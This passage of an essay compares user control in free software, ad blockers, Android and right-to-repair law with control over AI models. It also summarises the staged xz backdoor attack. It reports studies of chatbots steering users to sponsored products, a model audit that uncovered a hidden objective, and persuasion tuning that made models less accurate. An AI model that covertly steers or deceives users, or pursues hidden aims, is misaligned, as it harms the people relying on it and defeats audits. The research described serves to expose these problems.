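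Canonical's founder, Mark Shuttleworth, replied that the company didn't tell Amazon who was searching. He added that users already trusted Canonical with "root", or full control of their machines, because they installed its updates. His point was blunt but fair, since most people who use free software rely on whoever distributes it.

Ubuntu users could turn off online search in the settings or remove the Amazon feature. EFF wanted online search off by default. Stallman thought an off switch was inadequate because many people would never think to use it, and he urged his readers to stop recommending Ubuntu. Bacon (2012), in *On Richard Stallman and Ubuntu*, dismissed Stallman's spyware charge as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Bacon worked for Canonical at the time but wrote in a personal capacity.

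Stallman predicted that others would publish versions of Ubuntu without the online search feature, and anyone who wanted such a version could get one. But users did not leave en masse, and Canonical left the feature on for three and a half years. The Register (2016) reported that the company would turn it off by default in that April's release. Stallman gives his campaign part of the credit, but the long delay suggests that the threat of losing users wasn't very strong.

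Well-informed users could protect themselves in a minute, while people who didn't follow the dispute went on sending their searches to Canonical. Ubuntu's open code let outsiders check what the computer sent, but not what Canonical's server did with it.

### Audacity's telemetry

Collective control worked faster with Audacity, a free program for editing sound. The company Muse Group took it over in 2021 and proposed adding telemetry, which automatically reports how people use a program. The company argued that this would help it find difficult bugs, according to Hackaday's *Muse Group Continues Tone Deaf Handling of Audacity* (2021). Linux Format's *Audacity drama continues* reports that some of the data would have gone to Google and the Russian company Yandex.

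Muse Group publicly proposed adding telemetry to Audacity as a change to the code, and the proposal drew more than 1,000 comments. BetaNews' *Audacity bows to public pressure* (2021) reported that the company had dropped the plan by mid-May, blaming "communication mistakes". People who used Audacity to edit podcasts were spared the telemetry even if they had never heard of it.

A second dispute began in July over a privacy notice that mentioned collecting data for law enforcement. Corbet (2021), in *Another misstep for Audacity*, describes how headlines called the program spyware, someone quickly launched a fork, and contributors to the Linux distributions Debian, Fedora and openSUSE suggested dropping Audacity or reviewing it carefully. Then people read the code and found the planned data collection harmless. It covered the operating system version, the processor type and the user's internet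 address, which the company would keep for 24 hours. No released version collected any data yet.

Readable code also helped to clear a developer, Muse Group, of a false charge. Without the code, users would have had only the company's word that the charge was false. Corbet notes, however, that the accusation spread much further than the correction.

Linux Format counted more than fifty forks, but a fork is a lasting alternative only if someone maintains it for years. Commenters on Corbet's article reported that the maintainer of one fork, Tenacity, had resigned after severe harassment. Another commenter pointed out that Windows users download a copy the company built, so the published code doesn't prove much about the program they run. Debian's users have more assurance that the two match, because Debian itself builds its programs from the source code.

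### Ad blockers and the company that makes the browser

Ad blockers have brought user control to far more people than desktop Linux has. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people, or 30% of internet users, used one in late 2025. That included 629 million on mobile devices, up 27% since 2023, and 448 million on desktop computers, down 4%. eyeo makes Adblock Plus, so it has a stake in the figures, though ad blockers would still have a great many users if the true number were half as large.

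An ad blocker takes little effort to use. When someone opens a news site, the browser also requests advertisements and tracking software from other companies' servers. The blocker compares each request with a long list of rules and stops those that match. Volunteers and companies maintain these lists, so one person who spots a new advertising server can protect everyone who uses the same list.

The most popular browser, however, is Chrome, which belongs to Google, a company that earns most of its money from advertising. In 2018, Google announced a change to Chrome's extensions, the small add-on programs that include ad blockers. Ad blockers used to examine each request as it happened, but now they mostly have to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Google said this would stop malicious extensions from stealing data, but critics suspected that the company wanted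 to protect its advertising revenue.

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that the company disabled the old Manifest V2 extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025 and removed the last ones from its store on 31 August 2026. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* cites an estimate that 40 million people used uBlock Origin, one of the most powerful ad blockers, on Chrome.

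The change did less damage than many users had feared. In *Privacy vs. Profit*, Lukic and Papadopoulos (2026) compared old and new versions of four ad blockers, including uBlock Origin, and found no statistically significant loss in ad or tracker blocking. They tested their main sample of 114 websites ten times. One new version blocked about six more trackers than the old one, but the new versions more often left visible gaps where advertisements had been.

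This took the developers a lot of work. As *Privacy vs. Profit* describes, they converted their lists to the new format and found ways around other restrictions, and Google raised its limit on the number of rules after they complained. Most users only had to install a replacement. But the test can't show how well the new versions will work if advertisers change their methods, and Google can change its restrictions again.

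Users who don't trust Google can switch to Firefox, which still supports the older kind of blocking, or to Brave, which blocks ads by default. EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking* reports that Brave passed 100 million monthly users in October 2025. The threat of losing users to such browsers may have encouraged Google to compromise, though that is a guess.

The companies that make ad blockers have their own interests too. By default, eyeo's blockers let through "Acceptable Ads", which meet its standards for size and placement, and eyeo charges the largest advertisers to take part. According to its report, 96% of users leave this setting on, though another passage implies 94%. The default probably explains much of this, though users may also like the compromise.

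It is also unclear how many people chose to block advertisements. The eyeo figures count only people who took some action to get a product with a blocker. But Press Gazette's *Adblockers stop publishers serving ads to or even seeing 1bn web users* describes a study by the advertising technology company Ad-Shield of visitors whose ad blocking goes undetected by ordinary tools. Most hadn't chosen to block anything. Often someone else, such as their employer, had set up the blocker. Either way, a person can benefit from an ad blocker without understanding it.

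A similar tool for chatbots would have a harder job. It might well be able to hide the labelled ads below ChatGPT's replies, because they are separate from the answer. But when the booking chatbot in Wu and colleagues' test recommended the sponsored flight, the sales pitch was part of the reply, so a blocker would have no separate request to stop. It would have to judge the wording, and in Smith and colleagues' study, an AI model labelling manipulative replies barely agreed with the human researchers.

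### Android, where the code is open and the phone is not

Many people use free code without gaining much control from it. StatCounter, which estimates market share from website visits, put Linux at roughly 4% of desktop computers in 2025, but Linux is also at the core of Android, which runs most of the world's smartphones.

Google publishes Android's core as open source, so a phone maker can legally modify it. But most customers also want Google's app store, which is proprietary. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes the conditions for getting the store. Manufacturers had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser, and promise not to sell any devices running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved.

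The second condition made forking very risky, because a manufacturer that sold even one phone with an unapproved version could lose the app store on all its others. In July 2026 the court upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google. It also accepted the finding that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones, and that Google hadn't shown that quality alone explained why people used its products.

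A new restriction affects people who distribute apps. Since 30 September 2026, Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have checked whether the developers of apps from seven major stores have registered with Google. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will start extending the check to every country in January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

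The check applies to certified devices, which come with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites F-Droid's estimate that these are more than 95% of Android devices outside China. F-Droid distributes free Android apps and is one of the plan's main opponents. Android Authority reports that F-Droid has asked regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere to investigate.

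People can still install an unregistered app, but Google has made it slow. According to The Hacker News, they have to turn on developer mode, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and confirm their identity again. They can also use a tool for programmers. The wait is sensible because a phone scammer will find it hard to keep a victim under pressure for a whole day, but it will also put off people who just want an app from F-Droid. Hobbyists can avoid the fee and identity check only if they share an app with no more than 50 devices.

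So the same rule protects inexperienced users from scams but weakens volunteer distributors, such as F-Droid, that might protect them from another kind of manipulation. For most people the protection from scams probably matters more at present, because scams are common and few people use F-Droid. But those distributors would be more valuable if Google began to treat its users worse.

Other manufacturers restrict the device itself. The GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* calls this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder. A tivoized machine runs free software that its owner can read and modify, but it shuts down if it detects a modified version. Version 3 of the movement's main licence forbids this for consumer products, but Linux still uses version 2.

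Phones can have a similar lock. Android Authority's *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (2025) reported signs that Samsung was removing owners' option to replace the phone's operating system. Samsung had previously withheld this option only in the United States. A phone maker could likewise build its AI assistant on an open-weight model but block the phone from running any copy the company hadn't approved. These locks also obstruct repairs, which the next section covers.

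### Services on someone else's server

A server gives its operator more power over users than a locked phone gives its maker. Stallman writes in *Who does that server really serve?* that "you can never have control over a service someone else runs". The GNU Project's *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues* compares using such a service to running a proprietary program with surveillance and a universal back door. The operator receives everything the user sends and can change the software at any time without asking.

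Both points are true of a commercial chatbot, but "never" is a little too strong if control includes partial control. The travellers in Maier and colleagues' tests got much better recommendations by adding one sentence. But this worked only because the operator's prompt allowed it, and Stallman would reasonably call it influence, not control.

Companies can also profit from free code by running it on servers, without giving users any say over it. In 2021, the company Elastic changed the licence of its search software, partly to stop Amazon from selling it as an online service. Amazon responded by launching a fork, so a freedom meant to protect users from developers helped Amazon keep its product.

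Companies have gained a great deal from open source software. In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated that rewriting the most widely used open source programs from scratch would cost about $4 billion, and that companies would spend $8.8 trillion if the programs didn't exist and each company had to write its own replacements. The larger figure measures what companies avoid spending, not their profits. Some of that saving probably reaches customers through lower prices, but a cheaper service doesn't give them more control over it.

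### The xz backdoor

Collective control relies on someone finding the malicious code. The programmer Eric Raymond was optimistic about this, writing that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". An attack on a small compression program called xz tested that view in 2024.

Many versions of Linux include xz, but for years a single volunteer did most of the work on it. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making helpful contributions, gained the authority to publish new releases, and then carried out an attack in several stages.

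1. The attacker added two compressed files to the project, disguised as test data. They contained most of the malicious code.
2. The attacker put the instruction to unpack the code only in the release files that distributors download, and not in the public repository where people review changes.
3. When a distributor built xz for certain common Linux systems, the instruction inserted the malicious code.
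4. On some of those systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded xz, and the malicious code interfered with its check of the user's key. This could have let the attacker in.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) notes that a person looking at the repository would have seen nothing wrong. The first compromised version came out in late February and the second on 9 March.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also saw errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to xz and published his findings on 29 March, adding that he was "*not* a security researcher".

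The attack came fairly close to succeeding on a large scale. Freund wrote that few distributors had adopted the compromised versions, most of them only in pre-release systems. Linux Compatible lists warnings for Debian's testing version, Fedora 40, Arch, Gentoo and Kali. The final version of Fedora 40 and a major release of Ubuntu were both due in April. If logins had slowed by a twentieth of a second instead of half a second, the backdoor might well have reached servers around the world.

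Nobody found the xz backdoor by reading the code, so the case counts against the belief that publication alone leads to an audit. Openness helped the attacker, who could join the project under a false name. It also helped Freund, who could compare the release files with the repository and show others exactly what was wrong. Distributors could then quickly go back to an earlier version. But most ordinary users escaped the backdoor because distributors tried out new software for weeks or months before putting it in a stable release.

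### Do the same conditions hold for AI models?

Collective control worked in these cases because people could read the code, copy it cheaply, get it from distributors they trusted, and leave if a developer mistreated them. Open-weight models meet some of these conditions, and hosted chatbots meet fewer.

| Condition | Open-weight model | Hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Yes for the surrounding software, no for the weights | Usually no, though some companies publish their prompts |
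| Cheap copying | Yes for the file, but running a large model is expensive | No |
| Trusted distributors | Many sites offer models, but few test them for hidden aims | The company is the only distributor |
| Threat of exit | Strong, since users can keep the old version | Users can leave but can't take the model with them |

The biggest problem is that no one can read a model's weights, so outsiders have to rely on tests and audits. The xz attacker, by contrast, hid malicious code in just two files that people had no reason to read.

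People who never inspect a model can still benefit when others examine and modify it. Perplexity's R1 1776 was in effect a fork of DeepSeek-R1, made to remove its censorship. When Rager and colleagues found that some of the censorship had returned, Perplexity's customers got a fix without having to do anything. But this censorship was easier to detect than a subtle preference for one company's investment funds would be, because the subjects China censors are well known and a refusal is easy to see.

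A model may be expensive to run even though copying its file costs little. An Audacity fork runs on an old laptop, but most people could use a modified version of a large model only through a hosting company, so they would again depend on software running on someone else's server.

Distribution is the easiest condition to improve. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, but it lets almost anyone publish a model and doesn't vouch for how it behaves. An organisation like Debian could hold each new model back for a few weeks while volunteers tested it, then publish a checksum for the approved copy. But it usually couldn't rebuild the model from scratch, as Debian does with programs, and a delay wouldn't help much against a bias with no visible symptoms.

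Users can already put some pressure on AI companies by threatening to leave. Complaints brought GPT-4o back for a while, much as complaints stopped Audacity's telemetry, but nobody outside OpenAI could fork the model when the company removed it for good. Businesses can threaten to leave more credibly now that the best open-weight models are nearly as good as the closed ones, but a lonely person who has grown attached to one companion can't leave so easily.

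People also need a reason to leave. Ubuntu's users could see the Amazon products among their files, but few users of Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot said they noticed any bias.

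## What the right to repair shows about legal access and practical use

A farmer whose combine harvester breaks down during harvest knows at once that something is wrong, unlike most users of a biased chatbot. She also owns the machine, so if a legal right to inspect and repair products helps ordinary people anywhere, it should help her.

Supporters of the right to repair want owners to be able to fix their devices or take them to any mechanic they choose. They have won several laws and, in July 2026, a settlement with the company that makes John Deere tractors. But the right is of little use to someone who can't get the tools, can't afford them, or can't find a mechanic who has them.

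### How software stops a repair

A large modern tractor can have more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that monitor and run its functions. Replacing a faulty one takes five steps.

1. The tractor displays a fault code.
2. A mechanic connects a laptop with the manufacturer's diagnostic software, reads the details and runs tests.
3. The mechanic fits a new control unit.
4. The software downloads a file from the manufacturer and installs it on the new unit.
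5. The mechanic calibrates the unit and clears the code.

A manufacturer can block every step of the repair except the third, the only one that requires hand tools. It can charge a high price for the software or supply it only to its own dealers. It can also use part pairing, which means the machine accepts a new part only after the manufacturer's software has registered it. Pairing can stop a mechanic from reusing a working part from a scrapped machine. Mechanics also have to accept the manufacturer's contract terms to get the software, and a dealer who breaks the manufacturer's rules can lose the dealership.

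An owner who tries to bypass these locks may break the law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a digital lock on copyrighted material, which includes the software in a tractor. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The Librarian approved one for repairs to cars and tractors in 2015, and extended it in 2018 to people who do the work for the owner.

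However, an exemption permits only bypassing the lock. The law separately bans selling tools for that purpose, and the Librarian can't lift that ban. So a farmer may bypass the lock on her own tractor, but nobody may sell her the software to do it.

### What John Deere's customers could not do

In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Deere & Company, the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States. Five states became co-plaintiffs. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations, which Deere has neither admitted nor denied.

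Deere's dealers had the full version of its repair software. From 2017, farmers and independent mechanics could pay for a limited version, which cost $3,160 for the first year at the time of the lawsuit. It couldn't install software on a new control unit, run certain tests or search Deere's database of known problems and solutions. Farmers had to use a dealer for any repair that needed those functions, and dealers typically charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024.

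Farmers often couldn't tell in advance which repairs required a dealer. According to the complaint, only a dealer could resolve 2,958 fault codes across 14 families of equipment, but just 185 of those codes came with a message telling the owner to contact one. Some farmers therefore went straight to a dealer for jobs they could have done themselves.

According to the complaint, Deere's motive was to sell parts. Its dealers fitted Deere parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent mechanics more often bought cheaper ones. A Deere employee wrote that the limited software would be "cost prohibitive for nearly all customers", but that nobody could then accuse the company of withholding it.

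Deere's trade association promised in 2018 that manufacturers would provide repair tools, and Deere made a similar promise to a farmers' organisation in 2023. Colorado passed a law that year requiring manufacturers to provide the tools. Yet when the FTC filed its complaint, Colorado farmers could still get only the limited version, like farmers in the rest of the country.

Deere called the lawsuit baseless. It argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services because it didn't provide them directly (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). Dealers do employ the mechanics, but Deere decided which mechanics got the full software, and the FTC based its case on that.

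### What Deere must now provide

On 8 July 2026, the two sides filed an agreed order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere, for ten years, to offer owners and independent mechanics repair resources equivalent to those its dealers get.

| Subject | What Deere must do | What remains excluded |
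|---|---|---|
| Fault codes and tests | Let owners and independents read and clear codes and run tests | Some functions for one outside company's engines, until that company agrees |
| New parts | Let them install Deere's software on replacement control units | Ownership of Deere's software |
| Emissions shutdowns | Let them restart a machine after a repair | Anything that would break the law |
| Future tools | Provide them once more than half of US dealer locations have access | Tools in a smaller trial, and dealers' business software |
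| Types of machine | Cover farm equipment that relies on electronics | Construction and forestry equipment |

Deere must also tell its dealers not to retaliate against people who do their own repairs. Most duties apply from the date of the order, but Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide some functions, such as reprogramming a machine without an internet connection.

Deere must offer the tools at a "fair and reasonable" price. Its 2023 promise used the same words, but the order lists seven factors for judging the price, including what dealers pay and what farmers and independent mechanics can afford. The FTC's *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) explains that this should prevent Deere from offering tools at unaffordable prices. Deere must also report regularly on its prices and any complaints.

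The order will have the force of law only once the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. A separate lawsuit over its construction and forestry equipment continues, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

The order pays farmers nothing for past repairs. Deere agreed in April to pay $99 million to settle a farmers' class action, and the court has set a hearing on that settlement for January 2027. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* estimates a payment of about $395 per farmer after legal fees. It considers the FTC's settlement much better for future repairs because its terms are clearer and the agency can enforce them.

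### Safety, security and the case for locks

Manufacturers argue that repair software can be dangerous if misused. Someone who can reprogram an engine might disable its pollution controls or raise its power beyond what the brakes can handle. Phone makers similarly say they pair fingerprint and face sensors with individual phones so that a thief can't install a sensor that unlocks the phone for anyone.

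The security argument is strongest for remote access. In June 2023, the US road-safety regulator told carmakers not to comply with a Massachusetts law that gave owners and independent mechanics wireless access to vehicle data. It feared that a hacker could use the connection to take over the steering or brakes. Two months later, it accepted short-range wireless access, which would still let mechanics get the data but require an attacker to be near the car.

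Deere's case shows why regulators should test such arguments before accepting them. The FTC alleges that Deere cited clean-air rules when lobbying against repair laws, although its employees knew of official guidance that owners should get the same emissions repair tools as dealers. One dealer called environmental compliance "the magic bullet" for killing these laws. The FTC also alleges that Deere's repair function let dealers install software but not alter it, so giving farmers the same function wouldn't have let them alter it.

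### Rights that people cannot use

For cars, the most recent evidence comes from Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026), in *Closing Shop*, who surveyed independent US repair shops. In the past year, 88% of the mechanics had turned away at least one repair because they lacked the software. About one repair in five required a manufacturer's software, and mechanics spent an estimated 1.25 hours on each of these buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. The report puts the national cost at $12 billion a year:

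83 million hours × about $145 an hour ≈ $12 billion

All three authors work for organisations that campaign for repair rights, one of which, iFixit, also sells parts and tools. Their estimate values every hour at typical shop rates, but the true loss may well be smaller, since a mechanic can work on another car during a download. The 88% also counts a shop that turned away one car all year the same as one that turned away a car every week. Still, these shops repair cars for a living, so private owners probably find the software even harder to get.

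Car software can also direct owners to dealers. Wiens and colleagues describe a Lexus app that responds to an oil warning with a button for contacting a dealer. One garage owner told them that dealers have an advantage once a customer comes in for a diagnosis, because few people then ask for a second opinion. Drivers who have the right to go elsewhere may therefore never consider doing so.

Phone makers in the European Union have had to publish repair instructions and spare part prices since June 2025. *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules* (Opsomer, 2026) checked 2,334 smartphone records in the official product registry and found that only about 18% linked to usable information. Half had no web address, and nearly 5% referred people to the shopping sites Temu or AliExpress. Some of the manufacturers that failed to provide the information had still given themselves the top repair grade.

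Opsomer also works for iFixit, but anyone can check the registry. The finding counts phone models rather than sales, so it doesn't mean that 80% of phone buyers lack the information. Apple and Samsung, which sell far more phones than most of the companies in the registry, provided it, though customers had to click through several pages to reach it. Some other companies may have published instructions without entering the link in the registry. But software could find a blank field in seconds, and apparently no authority had checked. Opsomer blames a lack of staff in the member states.

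Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) lists eight US states with repair laws, and Techdirt had not seen any of them enforce one by late August 2026. The case against Deere relied on competition law instead. Four of the five states that joined it aren't on Techdirt's list, and Colorado, which had passed a law on farm equipment repair, did not join.

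### Who benefits from repair rights

People who repair their own machines gain most directly. The FTC's complaint says that many farmers do so but gives no figure. The price of Deere's newer repair software, PRO Service, suggests that self-repair may now be affordable for many of them. AgWeb's *John Deere PRO Service* reported at the software's launch that it would cost a farmer $195 a year for each machine. A farmer with three machines would pay $585 a year, which is about what a dealer charges for three to four and a half hours of labour.

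Independent mechanics had to pay $5,995 a year for the software. A mechanic who used it for 100 jobs a year would need to recover about $60 per job, but one who used it for ten would need to recover about $600. High fixed prices therefore favour busy shops, and a small rural garage may not find the software worth buying even though it now has a right to it.

Customers who use independent mechanics can save money without learning anything about repair. A Deere analysis cited in the complaint found that independents charged less per hour, on average, than Deere dealers in all but two states. Wiens and colleagues cite a 2020 report that car dealers in Massachusetts charged 36% more than independent shops for the same work.

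Competition could also help people who stay with the dealer. The class action against Deere covers more than 200,000 customers who bought repairs from Deere or its dealers. DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' expert estimated their overcharges at $190 million to $387.3 million, or roughly $950 to $1,940 each if spread evenly over 200,000 people. No trial tested the estimate, but it suggests that repair locks may have cost farmers money even if they never wanted to do their own repairs.

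The case for an even wider benefit is weaker. Wiens and colleagues argue that drivers pay for repair restrictions through their insurance, and note that US car insurance prices have risen 122% since 2012, compared with 40% for consumer prices overall. But crashes, medical bills and more expensive cars also affect premiums, so these figures don't show how much of the rise came from software locks. It is also too early to tell whether Deere's dealers will lower their rates.

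### Manuals, tools and repair shops for AI

A repair manual corresponds to a model's documentation, such as a list of known faults, a description of the training data or a published system prompt. A mechanic can use a manual to look up the reading a healthy sensor should give, but a model's documentation is usually less specific, because even the developer can't interpret the weights. The European registry suggests that a law requiring documentation will achieve little unless someone checks for blank entries.

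Diagnostic tools correspond to audit access. Deere's limited software, like a conversation with a chatbot, showed some symptoms but often not the cause. Its full software was more like access to a model's internals and training data, which helped the successful teams in the auditing game find a hidden objective.

The Deere order's rule that outsiders should get the same tools as insiders is useful for lawmakers. Applied to AI, it would let independent auditors use whatever a developer's own testers use. Developers would have a better security objection than Deere had, because someone who copied a powerful model's weights could remove its safeguards and misuse it. That objection is much weaker for the system prompt of a bank's chatbot, which an auditor could check for instructions to favour the bank's funds without seeing the weights.

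The AI equivalent of a repair shop would be an intermediary that tests or adjusts models for other people. A mechanic has to fix each tractor separately, but one audit of a bank's chatbot could protect every customer who uses it, at least until the bank changes the model or the prompt.

A farmer can take her tractor to another mechanic because she owns it, but a saver doesn't own her bank's chatbot and can't hand it over to anyone. An ordinary right to repair would help her with a model she had downloaded, but she would need a different law for the bank's chatbot, one that gave auditors access to a service the bank still controlled.

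### A tractor has a correct state

The biggest difference between a tractor and a model is that it's easier to agree on whether a tractor is fixed. Under the order, a tool is necessary for repair if a machine won't fully work "in accordance with factory specifications" without it. Deere and a farmer may disagree about the price of that tool, but they can agree on whether the engine starts and the sensor gives the right reading.

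There is no specification for which fund a chatbot should recommend to the saver. OpenAI's published rules require its models to be objective, but those rules can't determine how she should weigh low charges against the chance of higher growth. Two honest experts could retrain the same model in opposite directions, and each could reasonably call it repaired. For example, the Chinese government would presumably dispute Perplexity's description of its version of DeepSeek-R1 as unbiased.

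Factory specifications also come from the manufacturer. This causes little trouble with a broken tractor, because Deere and the farmer both want it to run. But if the bank designed its chatbot to sell the bank's funds, restoring the chatbot to its original specifications would restore the manipulation. The saver needs a way to change the design. The Deere order mostly doesn't provide this for tractors, since it gives farmers the means to reinstall Deere's software but doesn't require Deere to help them rewrite it.

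A bad repair to a model is also easier to miss. If a mechanic fits the wrong sensor, the fault code will probably come back. A retrained model can pass every test of its new behaviour and still get worse at something nobody tested, as the models trained on insecure code did. Its owner may even prefer the bad repair if it makes the model more flattering.

For some faults in AI products, the correct state is known. If a company says it runs a particular open-weight model, an auditor can compare its answers with those of the published weights. If a booking site promises to show every available flight, a missing flight is a fault whatever the traveller prefers. A repair law for AI could start with promises like these, because an auditor can check them without deciding what counts as good advice.

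## Who gains: ordinary users, intermediaries or skilled manipulators

A request that protects one traveller does little for travellers as a whole if hardly anyone makes it. In Maier and colleagues' trials, asking the booking chatbot for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable flight cut sponsored recommendations on open-weight models from 46.9% to 1.0%. The average for all travellers would depend on how many of them asked:

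average = (share who ask × 1.0%) + (share who don't ask × 46.9%)

| Share of travellers who make the request | Average rate of sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 46.4% |
| 5% | 44.6% |
| 30% | 33.1% |
| 50% | 24.0% |
| 100%, because software adds it by default | 1.0% |

These numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the request works as well in real bookings as in the trials, and that the chatbot would otherwise steer the people who make the request as often as everyone else. The second assumption is probably generous, since someone who knows to ask for a table might well have noticed the price difference without one.

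A mediocre protection that applies by default can do more good than an excellent one that users must remember to request. The least effective request that Maier and colleagues tested, which asked the model to act as an independent adviser, left the rate at 20.1%. If every traveller's software sent that request automatically, the average rate would be lower than if half of travellers remembered to send the most effective one.

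### How many people change a setting

The true share would depend on how much effort the protection takes. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), from a research institute at Georgetown University, reports that Meta correctly forecast that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature for taking a break from its apps. By contrast, about 30% of internet users have an ad blocker, which needs no attention once it is running. A request that the traveller has to remember to make at every booking seems closer to the break feature, although teenagers may be unusually keen to avoid interruptions.

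The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict their interests (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). They don't have to make this option the default, so users may have to select it themselves. About a fifth of users in one survey said they would opt out of personalised recommendations, but there seems to be no reliable public count of how many have.

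People who find the setting may also struggle to keep it. Meta's apps switched users back to the feed based on profiling when they moved between sections or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took the company to court over this. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) quotes the judges' finding that making people choose "again and again" leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices.

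Under a related rule, the setting must be "directly and easily accessible" where people view the content. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, invoked this rule against YouTube in *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026). Official audits may miss such problems. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), the auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach, but overlooked how people experienced it.

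Companies also have a reason to prefer protections that few people use. KGI reports that TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. A booking site that earns commission from sponsors might likewise offer a "neutral comparison" button only if it expected most customers to ignore it.

### What skilled persuaders can do with the same tools

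Someone who wants to manipulate others doesn't have this problem, because one competent team can set up a chatbot for everyone it reaches. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retraining and instructions can increase a model's persuasiveness.

In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. In the main groups, the model was told to persuade participants of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Final ratings in the main groups averaged 9.4 points higher than those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

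The table shows how much various changes added to the shift. After a model has learned from a vast amount of text, post-training trains it further to make it a useful assistant.

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| Different post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI (March 2025 version against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing the replies most likely to persuade, with open-weight models | 2.3 |
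| Choosing the replies most likely to persuade, with closed models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The result for small models is the most worrying for critics of open weights. Choosing the most persuasive replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a fairly recent laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on the largest closed models.

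However, this took more than a laptop, because the researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a version of GPT-4o to pick the replies. OpenAI could in principle refuse such a customer. A manipulator might be able to use an open-weight model for this step too, but the study didn't test that.

Not all of this persuasion is manipulation, since an argument from facts gives people reasons they can weigh. But the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made about 22 checkable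 claims per conversation, more than most people could check during a chat, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

A large Llama model told to make things up became less accurate but no more convincing, so false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. A persuader with a hidden aim may therefore do just as well by giving someone a lot of true but one-sided information, which is harder for a fact-checker to object to.

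A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. It is less clear whether people would have such conversations in daily life, because these participants were paid and many voters have little interest in debating policy with a chatbot. Those who do may find the AI very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

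### What influence operations have achieved

Covert campaigns already use open-weight models. CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, set up more than 300 fake websites between January and September 2025, many of them posing as local news outlets. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, found in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network was probably writing articles with two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 8B running on its own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

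A later study supports this. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. Fifty of the sites contained text that the model had apparently left in by mistake, such as comments on its instructions. In one article, the model had listed its instructions and reported that it had condemned Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky and talked about Vladimir Putin positively.

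To identify the model, the researchers had seven models rewrite the articles, since a model tends to change AI-written text less than human writing. The results pointed to the Llama 3 family, but also suggested that the network had used models from the French company Mistral.

Meta, which made Llama, could not switch off the copies on the CopyCop network's servers. But the model may not explain much of the network's reach. Insikt Group considers CopyCop's impact significant, mainly because sympathetic influencers spread its targeted stories, which included deepfakes and interviews with invented whistleblowers. The AI-written articles mostly filled out the sites. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news.

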